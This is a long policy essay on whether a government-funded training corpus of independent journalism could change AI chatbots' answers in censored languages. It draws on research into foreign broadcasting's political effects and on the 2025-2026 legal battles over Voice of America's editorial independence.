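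A funder could start by counting the developers who use the corpus. Downloads are easy to count but, like listeners' letters, reveal little. The funder would do better to list the models whose makers confirm that they trained on the corpus, and estimate how many people use each one in the relevant language. Where a company won't say, the funder could give its model the opening of an article from the corpus and see whether it completes the text, as DFRLab did with the RT story. The funder should also test similar articles that it has never released, since a model may guess some endings. A model that fails may still have trained on the corpus, because models memorise only part of their training data.

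The next step is to find out how many documents survive filtering. Developers' cleaning programs can remove text much as jamming blocked a broadcast, though developers usually don't intend this. Where developers have published their programs, a funder could run the corpus through them and count what remains in each language and on each subject. The subjects matter because a topic filter like TildeOpen's could remove most of the political reporting. Documents that developers already had from the web shouldn't count as a gain. Similarly, some of Radio Liberty's growth in 1989 came from listeners it took from other Western stations.

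The most important measure is whether answers change. Auditors could ask a model the same questions before and after its developer adds the corpus, and score the answers for accuracy and for how much they favour the government. New versions of a model differ in many other ways, so the auditors would also need to ask questions on subjects the corpus doesn't cover. If those answers improve just as much, the corpus is probably not the cause. Speakers of the language should check a sample of the scores.

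The auditors' funding should not depend on the corpus, because that would give them the same incentive as Radio Liberty's early interviewers, who were paid more when they found a listener. The auditors should choose their questions before seeing any results, and they should publish the cases in which developers ignored the corpus or the answers stayed the same.

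## Did foreign broadcasts change what people believed or did?

Foreign broadcasts changed attitudes and votes in several countries, but not always in the direction the broadcaster wanted. West German television made young East Germans more content with communist rule, and Serbian radio drew some Croats towards anti-Serbian parties. Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which chance factors such as terrain determine who can receive a station.

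Researchers look for such accidents because people choose what they listen to. Soviet liberals were far more likely than hardliners to tune in to Western radio, but they may have been liberal before they heard it, so comparing listeners with non-listeners can't show whether the broadcasts influenced them. A hill between a town and a transmitter, however, blocks the signal for everyone in the town, whatever their politics. If a similar town nearby has good reception and votes differently, the broadcasts are a likely reason.

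### Television in East Germany

Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance blocked the signal in much of the Dresden district in the south-east. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this gap to measure how watching affected support for the regime. Its data came from a survey that an East German youth research institute ran between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. The survey covered 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in Dresden and seven other districts. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, which gave them some reason to answer honestly.

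| How often respondents watched West German television | Dresden district | Other districts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily | 5% | 65% |
| Several times a week | 9% | 26% |
| Once a week | 2% | 2% |
| Less often | 14% | 4% |
| Never | 64% | 2% |
| No answer | 6% | 1% |

People who watched foreign television gave almost the same answers about the regime as people who never did. But critics of the regime may have been keener to watch, which would hide any tendency of watching to make people less critical. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers.

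Their basic calculation divides the difference in average support between the other districts and Dresden by the difference in the share of people who watched. They divide because better reception can affect only people whose viewing it changes. Among those who answered, about 98% in the other districts watched at least occasionally, compared with 32% in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points. If support were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden on a four-point scale, the effect of watching would be 0.10 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.15 points. That is close to the researchers' unadjusted estimate for belief in Marxism-Leninism.

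After adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television raised East Germans' agreement with three statements in favour of the regime by 0.19 to 0.26 points. This is equivalent to between a fifth and a quarter of viewers moving up one answer, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree". Kern and Hainmueller put the average increase in support at 11% to 15%.

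They think the main reason was entertainment. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and West German programmes made the evenings less dull. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Reports of crime and unemployment may also have put viewers off the West. Viewers' attachment to West Germany did fall, but by less than half as much, and that estimate could be due to chance. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country, and documents from the party and secret police archives, supported the main finding.

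The result depends on Dresden being an ordinary district in other respects. It did not stand out on 24 social and economic indicators, or in the 1946 elections, held before television arrived. Few people could have moved away for better reception, since the average East German moved to another county about once in a lifetime. But Dresden was the only one of the eight districts without a signal, so anything else that made people there unhappy in 1988 could be mistaken for an effect of television. The study also measures only the combined effect of political programmes and entertainment, so the political programmes may have damaged the regime a little while the entertainment helped it more.

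### Protests in 1953 and 1989

Support in a survey is different from willingness to protest. When East Germans began to demonstrate in 1989, their own media first ignored the protests and then blamed a few troublemakers, while West German television broadcast pictures of them. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) covers an article in which Kern rejects many scholars' conclusion that these pictures spread the revolt by showing viewers that others had protested successfully.

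According to the theory of information cascades, people become more willing to join a protest as they learn how many others have joined, so television should speed up the process. In *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015) could not find evidence that television played an important part. In *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, they warn that existing data can't establish whether mass media help or hinder protest under authoritarian governments.

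Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there was none. People in Dresden could hear about a demonstration in Leipzig from a relative who had seen it on television. Such conversations would make places with and without reception more alike, so comparing them would understate television's effect.

A study of an earlier uprising found a similar result. In June 1953 protests spread quickly across East Germany, and observers on both sides of the Iron Curtain attributed this to RIAS, an American station in Berlin. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared protests in municipalities with strong RIAS signals to those in municipalities with weak ones. They found no evidence that the broadcasts had spread the uprising, and suggest that ties between people mattered more.

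### The BBC and the Italian resistance

The largest effect in favour of a foreign broadcaster comes from wartime Italy. After the Allies took the south in 1943, German forces and Italian fascists held the rest of the country and fought partisans there. The BBC's Italian service, known as Radio Londra, broadcast for more than four hours a day. It carried news, arguments against the regime, and coded messages that told partisans when and where Allied aircraft would drop supplies.

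*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspots to estimate the broadcasts' effect. Signals from Britain reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and sunspots change how well it reflects them. The researchers simulated the monthly signal in 5,873 municipalities, then tested whether there was more resistance in a municipality in months when its reception was unusually good, after removing changes common to all municipalities that month.

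The study counted episodes of Nazi and fascist violence in response to resistance, because no one had recorded partisan activity by place and month. The average was 0.051 episodes per municipality per month. Each extra unit of signal strength added 0.029 episodes. The standard deviation of signal strength, a measure of its typical variation, was 5.4 units, so a rise of that size added about 0.16 episodes, about three times the average. Sunspots probably changed signal strength by less than this in most months, because the standard deviation also includes differences between regions and seasons that the method removes.

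The broadcasts seem to have worked by coordinating fighters, not by winning people over. Good reception in earlier months made no difference, although its effect should have lasted if the broadcasts had changed people's minds. The fascist station and the Allied forces' own station, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had no measurable effect. Municipalities with better BBC reception over the whole war didn't vote differently in 1946, although the researchers consider that comparison less reliable.

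Radio Londra, the BBC's Italian service, told partisans about that night's air-drops, which a training corpus couldn't do. The service also shows that people can trust a source without being persuaded by it. Historians agree that Italians trusted its broadcasts, which were meant to turn civilians against the regime, but Gagliarducci and colleagues found no lasting political effect.

### Votes in Russia

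Better evidence of persuasion comes from Russia's 1991 presidential election, the country's first democratic one. Garcia-Arenas (2016), in *Essays on political economy*, also used changes in the ionosphere, this time to estimate how well each electoral district could receive Radio Liberty. Garcia-Arenas found that the broadcasts reduced support for the communists and significantly increased the vote for Boris Yeltsin. The results held up in placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

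This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to repeat the work of a surrogate broadcaster, but the timing was unusual. Jamming had ended and the communist system was collapsing. Voters could also act on what they heard by choosing another candidate, which listeners in Turkmenistan cannot do today.

Independent reporting from inside a country can also change votes. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without the channel and found that it cut the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points. A corpus of local journalism would be more like this channel's reporting than like Radio Londra's messages to partisans. But viewers could watch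 the channel at home throughout the campaign, while a chatbot user might see only one or two relevant answers.

### Reactions in Croatia and Ukraine

Foreign broadcasts can also turn listeners against the broadcasting country. Eastern Croatia was a battlefield in the 1990s, and many Croats there can pick up Serbian public radio, which is meant for listeners in Serbia. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) found more votes for extreme nationalist parties and more anti-Serbian graffiti in Croatian villages with reception. A 2012 version of the study reports that some voters switched to these parties from a moderate nationalist one. In a laboratory experiment, listening to Serbian radio also increased anti-Serbian feeling among Croats.

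Most of these listeners tuned in for the non-political programmes and came across political content along the way, as people do when they use a chatbot for homework or translation. Their reaction shows that people can be affected by material they didn't seek out. But they knew the station was Serbian and had recently fought a war with Serbs, so they were probably reacting to the source as much as to the content. Chatbot users don't see who wrote the training text, so they are less likely to react in this way.

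Audiences in one country can also react in opposite ways. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) studied parts of Ukraine that could and could not receive Russian television during the 2014 elections, after Russia had annexed Crimea. On average, reception substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Peisakhin and Rozenas attribute this to persuasion, not to higher turnout among existing supporters.

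The average combines different effects on different viewers. Peisakhin and Rozenas report in *When does Russian propaganda work* that Russian television most influenced people who were already inclined to believe it, and that it pushed viewers on both sides further apart. Peisakhin also argues, in Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People*, that directly countering biased Russian coverage may do more harm than good. If so, a corpus funder would do better to pay for plain reporting than for articles that rebut the state's claims one by one. But the study tested neither kind of article, and Russian television in 2014 was far more aggressive than most independent journalism.

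### Beijing students with an open internet

All these studies depend on people tuning in. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when people can get foreign media but have little interest in it. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing in late 2015. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, and 331 of the students already used software to get round it. Chen and Yang gave 963 of the others, chosen at random, 18 months' free use of a good version of such software, worth $25 a month.

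Of the students who received only the software, 55% activated it. Ignoring messages doesn't fully explain why the others didn't, since 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active users of the software spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

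Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging 650 of the 963 students to read blocked news outlets. For the first two months, they sent newsletters describing these outlets and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media, but the students' reading barely changed. They then ran four short quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Time on that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the software. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks when the site published more stories that Chinese media had censored.

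The reading also changed what they thought. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behiors?* reports that these students' trust in the government was 21.3% lower than that of students without access, and that they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. When Chen and Yang ranked the students on all the outcomes together, the median student in this group rose moderately, from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The students became no more likely to protest. Their roommates also learned a little: if one student knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question on it correctly.

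Chen and Yang conclude that students showed little interest at first because they had never had much foreign news and so underestimated its value. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). Fear doesn't seem to explain the initial lack of interest, since a payment of $2.50 was enough to overcome it. Trust in the government doesn't seem to explain it either. At the start, about 69% of students said they did not completely trust the central government, and the share was the same when the survey used a method that hid individual answers.

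Most participants attended one of China's best universities, so other people might respond differently. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group. The experiment is still stronger evidence than a comparison of regions, because the researchers assigned the software at random and could see which foreign sites the recipients visited.

Accurate foreign news doesn't always make readers more critical of their own government. In *Information from Abroad*, Huang and Yeh gave 1,200 Chinese internet users a choice of foreign articles. People who admired the West and thought less of their own government tended to choose articles that were positive about foreign countries or negative about China. Yet those who chose the relatively positive articles about other countries could come away with a better opinion of China, perhaps because they had imagined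 life abroad as even better than the articles described. A corpus could therefore make a chatbot more accurate and also make some of its users more satisfied with their government. A funder who measured success by criticism of the regime would count that as a failure.

### Can a chatbot's answers change political views?

Experiments in democracies suggest that politically slanted chatbots can change people's opinions. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had American Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People who used a slanted chatbot were more likely to adopt its views, even when these conflicted with their own party's position. Those who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected.

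This experiment comes closest to showing what a corpus might do, because participants were free to ask what they liked and the slant came through in the answers. But the researchers deliberately slanted the models and asked about subjects on which many participants had no firm opinion. Someone who has heard a government's account of a famous event since childhood may be harder to influence.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested firmer opinions in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. They had voters talk to a model instructed to argue for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers describe such effects as larger than those of typical video advertisements. In Canada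 and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

A model trained on independent news wouldn't be designed to persuade anyone, so these numbers are probably close to an upper limit for a single conversation. The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, which is more relevant to a corpus than the size of the effect. They became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Some of the facts they used were wrong, and a corpus could supply accurate ones about places where a model has few other sources. However, neither experiment took place in a country where the state controls the press.

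### From radio listeners to chatbot users

A corpus avoids the main obstacle that Chen and Yang found. Their students had to decide to visit a foreign news site, and almost none did until someone paid them. A student who asks a chatbot trained on the corpus for help with an essay on Hong Kong doesn't have to seek out an outlet. Waight and colleagues analyzed real conversations and found that many people who raise political subjects with ChatGPT in Chinese just want it to write something.

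People still have to raise the subject, though, and the corpus has to change the answer they get. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users ask about politics in a given month, and the corpus noticeably changes one in five of the answers. About 2% of users would see a difference, and only some of them would change their minds. A regular Radio Liberty listener, by contrast, heard hours of news chosen by its editors. A corpus would probably affect each person much less, so it would need to reach many more people to matter as much.

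Reaching users is harder in some contested languages than in others. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so people there need software that gets past the firewall, as the students did. Surveys from 2010 and 2015 that Chen and Yang cite found that about 3% of internet users and 5% of city residents regularly used such software. A useful chatbot might draw more people past the firewall than a newspaper can, just as Google and YouTube attracted the students who ignored the news. But Chinese users can also choose capable domestic models, such as DeepSeek's, that are free and need no special software. Unlike a foreign radio broadcast, which can reach listeners directly, a corpus can reach users of these models only if the developers choose to train on it.

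People may care more about having access to a chatbot than about its politics. A model that learned good Uyghur or Turkmen from an independent corpus would also help its users with translation, schoolwork and official forms. West German television made life under communism more bearable, and a helpful chatbot might do the same for people under another government. That would be reason enough for some funders to pay for the corpus, but it would not weaken the government and might even make people more tolerant of it.

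Hiding the source from users has practical effects as well as raising a question of fairness. Soviet listeners could compare stations and decide which to trust. The students in Chen and Yang's study came to trust the *New York Times* by reading it, and many later wanted to pay for continued access. People can't come to trust a newspaper this way if a model is trained on its articles but doesn't show where its answers come from. A training corpus alone would therefore not create an audience for the journalists who wrote it, though a chatbot that searches the web and links to independent outlets could introduce readers to them.

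Researchers could test the corpus's effect on users more cleanly than the broadcast studies that relied on differences in reception caused by hills or sunspots. They could randomly assign volunteers to a model trained with or without the corpus, and survey them before and after several weeks of use. The surveys should measure knowledge separately from approval of the government. Volunteers inside Turkmenistan or Xinjiang could face serious risks for taking part. Emigrants would be safer to recruit but, like the travellers whom Radio Liberty interviewed, they may differ from the people who stayed at home.

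## Can the government that pays be kept out of the content?

Laws can make it harder for a government to edit the journalism it pays for, but they have been much less effective at stopping the government from closing a newsroom or changing who runs it. American international broadcasting has the longest record on this question, from secret CIA funding in 1950 to an appeals court ruling in November 2026.

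An editorial firewall is a set of rules that bars the funding government from directing what journalists publish. A corpus would need one too, because officials could influence it by choosing its sources, removing articles or refusing to renew its budget.

### Secret money from the CIA

When Radio Free Europe went on the air in 1950, its managers presented it as a private station run by a committee of American citizens. A fundraising campaign, the Crusade for Freedom, asked the public for donations, but most of the money came from the CIA, which also paid for Radio Liberty from its first broadcast in 1953. Secrecy let Washington deny responsibility for what the stations broadcast, and the exiles who worked there could speak more bluntly than an official station could.

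The CIA controlled the budgets and helped set broad policy, but the exiles had considerable day-to-day freedom. In 1967 American journalists investigating the agency's secret support for a student organisation also exposed its links to Radio Free Europe. The payments continued until 1971, when Senator Clifford Case described them publicly and proposed that Congress fund the stations openly. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to close both stations as relics of the Cold War. Congress chose to fund them, and in 1973 it created a board to distribute the money and oversee the stations.

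Open funding doesn't seem to have driven listeners away, since Radio Liberty's estimated weekly reach was about the same in 1985 as in 1973–74. The earlier estimates are too rough to show whether the exposure itself reduced the audience. Soviet media had been calling the stations CIA fronts for years, so many listeners had presumably heard the charge and kept listening.

A corpus with a secret funder would be in a weaker position than Radio Liberty, which listeners could judge by its programmes. Developers who discovered the hidden sponsor could quickly drop the whole collection. Its writers could also face prosecution for work they did not know a foreign government had paid for.

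### Hungary in 1956

Hungarians rose against their communist government on 23 October 1956. Soviet troops crushed the revolt after launching a second, much larger attack on 4 November. Hungarian exiles at Radio Free Europe broadcast from Munich throughout. Critics later accused the station of encouraging people to fight on by promising Western help that never came.

William Griffith, the station's political adviser, reviewed the scripts that December. He found few outright breaches of policy, but some were serious. One programme implied that foreign help would come if the rebels set up a central military command. Others gave tactical advice, including how to fight tanks. On 4 November a press review quoted a British newspaper's prediction that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians held out for three or four days. The station's commentators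 had also attacked Imre Nagy, the reformist prime minister, while he was trying to negotiate a way out.

The West German government examined the tapes because the station operated on its territory. In January 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer said they contained no promise of armed help, though some remarks were open to misinterpretation. A. Ross Johnson, who later directed Radio Free Europe, reached a similar conclusion after studying the records. Johnson was defending his own institution, but the finding has held up fairly well. However, it covers only whether the station promised help, and people listening through jamming during a battle were unlikely to distinguish a promise from a hopeful quotation.

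The CIA had not ordered any of this, and the worst broadcasts went against American policy. Managers gave the Hungarian service general guidance but didn't routinely check its scripts before broadcast. After the uprising, they replaced some staff, reviewed more scripts in advance and tightened the rules against tactical advice and incitement.

Therefore, even if officials stay out of the content, someone who reads the language well still has to check the work and be able to reject it. A reckless article in a training corpus wouldn't reach people in the middle of a battle, as a broadcast could, but it would be harder to correct because developers might already have trained models on it.

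### A charter, a firewall and a rule that lasted four months

Voice of America (VOA) is staffed by federal employees, so it never had the distance from government that the CIA's stations claimed. Its main protection was a charter that Congress made law in 1976. The charter requires VOA to provide news that is "accurate, objective, and comprehensive" and to portray all of American society. It also requires VOA to present American policies clearly, along with responsible discussion of them. Officials and journalists have disagreed ever since about how much weight to give that last duty.

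The International Broadcasting Act of 1994 added the firewall by placing the stations under a bipartisan board and requiring it to respect their professional independence. In 2016 Congress transferred the board's powers to a single chief executive, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The law still required the chief executive to respect the journalists' independence, but a bipartisan board no longer stood between the journalists and the president.

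The outgoing board tried to fill the gap in June 2020 with a detailed regulation that barred everyone outside the newsrooms, including the agency's own executives, from trying to direct or pressure journalists. Michael Pack, whom President Trump had chosen as chief executive, took over that month and repealed the rule in October, arguing that it prevented him from managing the agency. He could repeal it because the agency itself had issued it.

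VOA journalists sued over interference in personnel decisions and coverage. According to CJR's *VOA's Legal Fight for Independence* (2026), they alleged that managers had investigated staff for political bias and suppressed stories "insufficiently supportive" of Trump. The judge rejected some of their claims but found for them on free speech and ordered the government to stop interfering. Congress then strengthened the law in 2021, so the head of a network can now be removed only with the approval of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board, a separate bipartisan body of seven members.

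### The BBC's arrangement

The Foreign Office also funded the BBC World Service directly until 2014, when the cost moved to the licence fee that British households pay for television. Since 2016 the Foreign Office has again paid a substantial share, roughly a third in recent years. The BBC's royal charter guarantees its editorial independence, but the foreign secretary agrees the World Service's objectives with the BBC and has a say in which languages the service uses. Ministers can therefore influence who receives a service without changing what it reports.

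British ministers have sometimes wanted a say in what the BBC broadcasts abroad. During the Suez crisis of 1956, they objected when the BBC's overseas services reported opposition at home to the invasion of Egypt. The government threatened to cut the services' grant and installed a Foreign Office liaison officer in their headquarters, but the BBC continued to report the opposition. Budget cuts have had a more visible effect than arguments about content. The BBC closed five language services after the government reduced the grant in 2010.

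The BBC, which Soviet listeners rated more credible than the American stations, is also Britain's main domestic broadcaster. A minister who interferes with it risks a public row with an organisation that most voters use, and a charter can't supply that protection. Few American voters have ever listened to Voice of America, and even fewer people in any democracy would notice a change to a corpus in Turkmen.

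### The shutdown of March 2025

On 14 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees VOA and funds the other stations, to shrink to the minimum the law required. The administration openly disliked the journalism. The next day the White House published examples of what it called VOA's "leftist bias", and Kari Lake, the president's adviser at the agency, said VOA was "not salvageable".

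The agency put about 1,300 VOA employees on leave (Hoyt, *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute*, 2026). VOA stopped reporting for the first time in its history. Some foreign stations that relied on its programmes went off the air, and others played only music (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Widakuswara v. Lake*, 2025). Radio Free Europe's grant also expired, which left it without money from Congress that April.

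Lake also argued that taxpayers fund VOA, yet no one they elect can correct it. She told a House committee in June 2025 that the firewall should be removed and that VOA's content "should be in alignment with our foreign policy". A similar objection would apply to any publicly funded corpus, since voters can reasonably ask who is accountable for it. But Congress is elected too, and it had repeatedly written the journalists' independence into law.

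Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency on 22 April to bring back its staff, restore grants to two other stations and resume VOA's programmes. Eleven days later an appeals court suspended the orders on staff and grants but left the order to resume programmes in force, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abramowitz v. Lake*. The agency later reported that 86 employees were working for VOA and its sister service for Cuba. Lamberth wrote in an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the report was too noncommittal for him to discern an intent to restore programming.

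The journalists won twice more in March 2026. Lamberth first voided Lake's actions as acting head of the agency between July and November 2025, because she had no legal authority to hold the post. Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026) quotes a statement in which Lake called him an activist judge and said voters had given Trump a mandate to cut bureaucracy. Ten days after the first ruling, Lamberth ruled that the drastic reduction of VOA was unlawful and ordered more than 1,000 employees back to work. On 1 April the appeals court halted their return while it considered the government's appeal.

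VOA worked in 49 languages before the shutdown, six by January 2026 and eight by October, according to CJR and the *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* from SaveVOA, a campaign to restore the station. The State Department's inspector general reported in September that the agency could not show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits of its cuts, most of which it made in one day. VOA restarted its main English website on 5 October, using translations of stories from the eight remaining services.

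### A mouthpiece for the administration?

Four VOA journalists, PEN America and Reporters Without Borders went back to court on 23 March 2026, arguing that officials had failed to close VOA and were now trying to control what it published. Their case, *Newhouse v. USAGM*, matters more for a corpus than the attempted shutdown does, because a developer would notice a missing collection but might not notice altered content.

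Newhouse, Tanzeem and colleagues' *Complaint* (2026) focuses on VOA's Persian and Mandarin services. The plaintiffs allege that Ali Javanmardi, an agency employee who oversaw the Persian service, banned mentions of Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. They also allege that the service muted the sound of a protest in Norway when the crowd began chanting in support of the monarchy. In January 2026 Javanmardi reportedly told staff that he had to approve every guest in advance. One journalist lost his contract days after complaining about censorship.

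Lake defended the change in an interview, saying that VOA had favoured the monarchist side of the opposition and that America's policy was not to choose Iran's next leader. A good editor might well worry about giving one exile too much attention, but would normally respond by interviewing that exile's rivals as well. Lake's stated reason was American policy, and in the same interview she said, "we're getting the President's message out."

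The Mandarin example more closely resembles the problem this corpus is meant to solve. In January 2026, VOA's Chinese service published an article crediting Trump's "dealmaking ability" with halting or restraining eight conflicts. The plaintiffs found the same phrase in several White House press releases and in the National Security Strategy. If an American agency distributes set phrases through a newsroom, models could learn them just as they learn phrases from scripted Chinese news.

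These allegations come from one side of a lawsuit, and many rest on "information and belief", a legal term for things the plaintiffs think are true but have not yet proved. The published articles and Lake's public remarks are easier to check. The Hill had reported the ban on mentioning Pahlavi before the lawsuit began, according to CJR.

The government's public reply relied on the charter. Alex Nicoll, a spokesperson for the agency, told CJR that the law requires broadcasting "that reflects US policy and the interests of the American people", and that the agency is responsible for making sure VOA complies. The charter does require VOA to present American policy, but it also requires comprehensive news, which is hard to reconcile with articles that quote only the president and his officials. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, and the plaintiffs filed their opposition on 31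 July.

The plaintiffs also allege that the agency hired people as its own employees and then assigned them to run VOA's language services, which would let officials bypass a firewall without repealing it. The law requires the agency to respect VOA's independence, but that requirement offers little protection if the agency's own staff are the editors.

### The ruling on VOA's director

VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, had sued separately over his removal. On 10 November 2026 three appeals judges unanimously upheld an order that bars the agency from firing him without the advisory board's approval. They called this requirement "a durable barrier" protecting VOA's journalism. They also rejected the government's argument that the requirement takes too much power from the president, reasoning that he has adequate control over the board, which can remove the director.

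In practice the board can't act. Trump removed six of its seven members in 2025, and the secretary of state automatically holds the seventh seat, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks US Officials From Firing Voice of America Director* (2025) explains. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler questions the value of controlling a body that can't act. He expects the administration to seek further review, ultimately in the Supreme Court, which recently affirmed the president's general power to remove agency heads.

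Abramowitz keeps his title because nobody can lawfully dismiss him until the Senate confirms new members to the empty board, but he has not regained control of his newsroom. After the ruling, he said the government no longer had any reason to keep him from doing his job, according to Democracy Now!'s *Federal Appeals Court Rules Trump Admin Illegally Fired Head* (2026). The agency had put him on leave almost twenty months earlier.

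Money can arrive just as late. The Open Technology Fund, which supports software for getting round censorship, sued the same agency for money that Congress had approved for 2025. A judge ruled in March 2026 that withholding it was unlawful. In July, almost ten months after that budget year had ended, the two sides told the court that the fund had received the money, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. An organisation without savings could win a case like this but close before the money arrived.

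### Help from Europe

In May 2025 the European Union promised Radio Free Europe €5.5 million in emergency funding, and Sweden pledged a smaller sum. The EU's contribution was only about 4% of the station's previous annual budget of roughly $140 million. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the union could not replace American funding around the world and would concentrate on countries in its own neighbourhood.

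This helped in the short term, but the station could not have survived on it for long. The case also shows that new donors bring their own priorities. European funders might care much more about Belarusian than about Turkmen or Uyghur, so a corpus that relied on them after losing its first sponsor could drop the languages that most need it.

### What officials could still do to a corpus

A corpus has one protection that broadcasters lack, because under a standard open licence a publisher can stop offering a file but can't withdraw permission from people who already have a copy. The officials who took over VOA in 2025 could not recall the VOA articles already in Multilingual Open Text or rewrite the copies on other people's computers. If a government took over a corpus in the same way, developers could keep using the last version they trusted.

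New versions are more vulnerable. If Multilingual Open Text had still been collecting VOA's new pages in January 2026, it would have added the article on Trump's dealmaking to its Mandarin collection as independent news. Every document therefore needs a publication date and a record of who controlled the newsroom at the time. Someone also has to be willing to drop a source when control of its newsroom changes.

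Officials could also influence a collection by choosing whom to pay, without altering any article. In August 2026 the Trump administration was planning to spend $4 million on right-wing media in Europe, according to *Trump administration plans $4 million for right-wing media in Europe, sources say* (Pamuk and Carsten, 2026). The State Department says the programme is meant to promote free speech and strengthen transatlantic ties. If a government paid only such outlets to contribute to a corpus, the corpus would lean to the right even if the outlets kept full control of their journalism. A left-wing government could do the same with outlets it liked.

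Deletion is harder to regulate, because some requests will be legitimate. A contributor may face arrest, or relatives at home may receive threats. Russia designated Ksenia Turkova, one of the *Newhouse* plaintiffs, a "foreign agent" in 2025 over work she had done openly. An editor should be able to remove a writer's name or article from later versions, but copies of earlier versions will survive, and contributors need to know this before they agree to an open licence. For people still living in Turkmenistan or Xinjiang, leaving the name out from the start would be safer.

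The table sets out rules that would cover these pressures. Most of them respond to something that went wrong at the broadcasters.

| What officials might do | Rule for the corpus |
|---|---|
| Choose sources that support their policy | The government agrees the languages and the total budget. Editors outside government choose the sources using published criteria, and criticism of the funder is never a reason for exclusion. |
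| Put loyal people in charge | No employee of the funder may hold an editorial post. Directors serve fixed terms, and only an independent board can dismiss them. |
| Leave the board empty | Several institutions appoint its members, who stay until their successors arrive. No single government can remove them. |
| Delete or rewrite articles | Archives in several countries hold every numbered release. A public log gives a reason for each change, in general terms where details could endanger someone. |
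| Threaten to withhold money | Several governments pay for a number of years in advance, and none supplies more than a third. A reserve covers storage if they all stop. |
| Ignore the rules | The rules are part of a contract that the editors can enforce in court. |

Archives can check for secret changes with a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter produces a different code. If the editors publish the code with each release, anyone can confirm later that a copy is unaltered. This costs almost nothing, but it only proves that the file is the one the editors released, not that they chose its contents fairly.

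The rules still have to address Lake's complaint that nobody oversees a publicly funded newsroom. A funder should be able to audit the accounts and commission outside reviewers who read the language to check a sample of articles for errors. It should receive their report when the public does. The editors would then have to correct mistakes or explain why they disagree, but officials would have no chance to suppress an article first. Speakers of the language could have a formal role in choosing the editors and reviewing their decisions.

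Of these rules, governments are most likely to resist paying in advance, since legislatures usually approve money one year at a time. But paying in advance is more realistic for a corpus than for a broadcaster. At the rate Estonia spends on its language collection, ten years of work would cost about €10 million, a small fraction of what Congress approved for USAGM for 2026 alone. A government could pay for a decade of cleaning, licensing and storage in one budget. A newsroom that produces new reporting costs much more, so it would probably still need new funding every year.

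## Would the corpus replace one state's narrative with another's?

It could, even if officials never touched the text. A newsroom with full editorial independence still chooses which subjects to cover, and a model trained on its articles can reproduce those choices without revealing who paid for them. The risk is greatest in small languages such as Turkmen, where a new collection would have the most influence. A funder can test for this by checking whether training on the corpus makes a model's answers more accurate about both countries or only more favorable to the funding country.

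### Articles that lose their source

Waight and colleagues compare the effect of state media on models to a covert influence operation, because it "severs information and opinion from their source".

The same is true of text that a democracy pays for. Suppose the United States funds articles about Xinjiang, and a developer trains a model on them. A student in Kazakhstan who asks the model about the region gets an answer based partly on those articles. Every sentence may be accurate, but the government would still be using the kind of hidden influence it objects to, because the student has no chance to wonder why it wanted the articles written or which articles it didn't fund.

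Opinion pieces make the problem worse. *The story China wants you to swallow* (Radio Free Asia, October 2026) criticised China's marketing of fish farmed in Xinjiang. Its headline begins with "Commentary", so readers know it is an opinion piece. A model trained on it could repeat the argument without that label.

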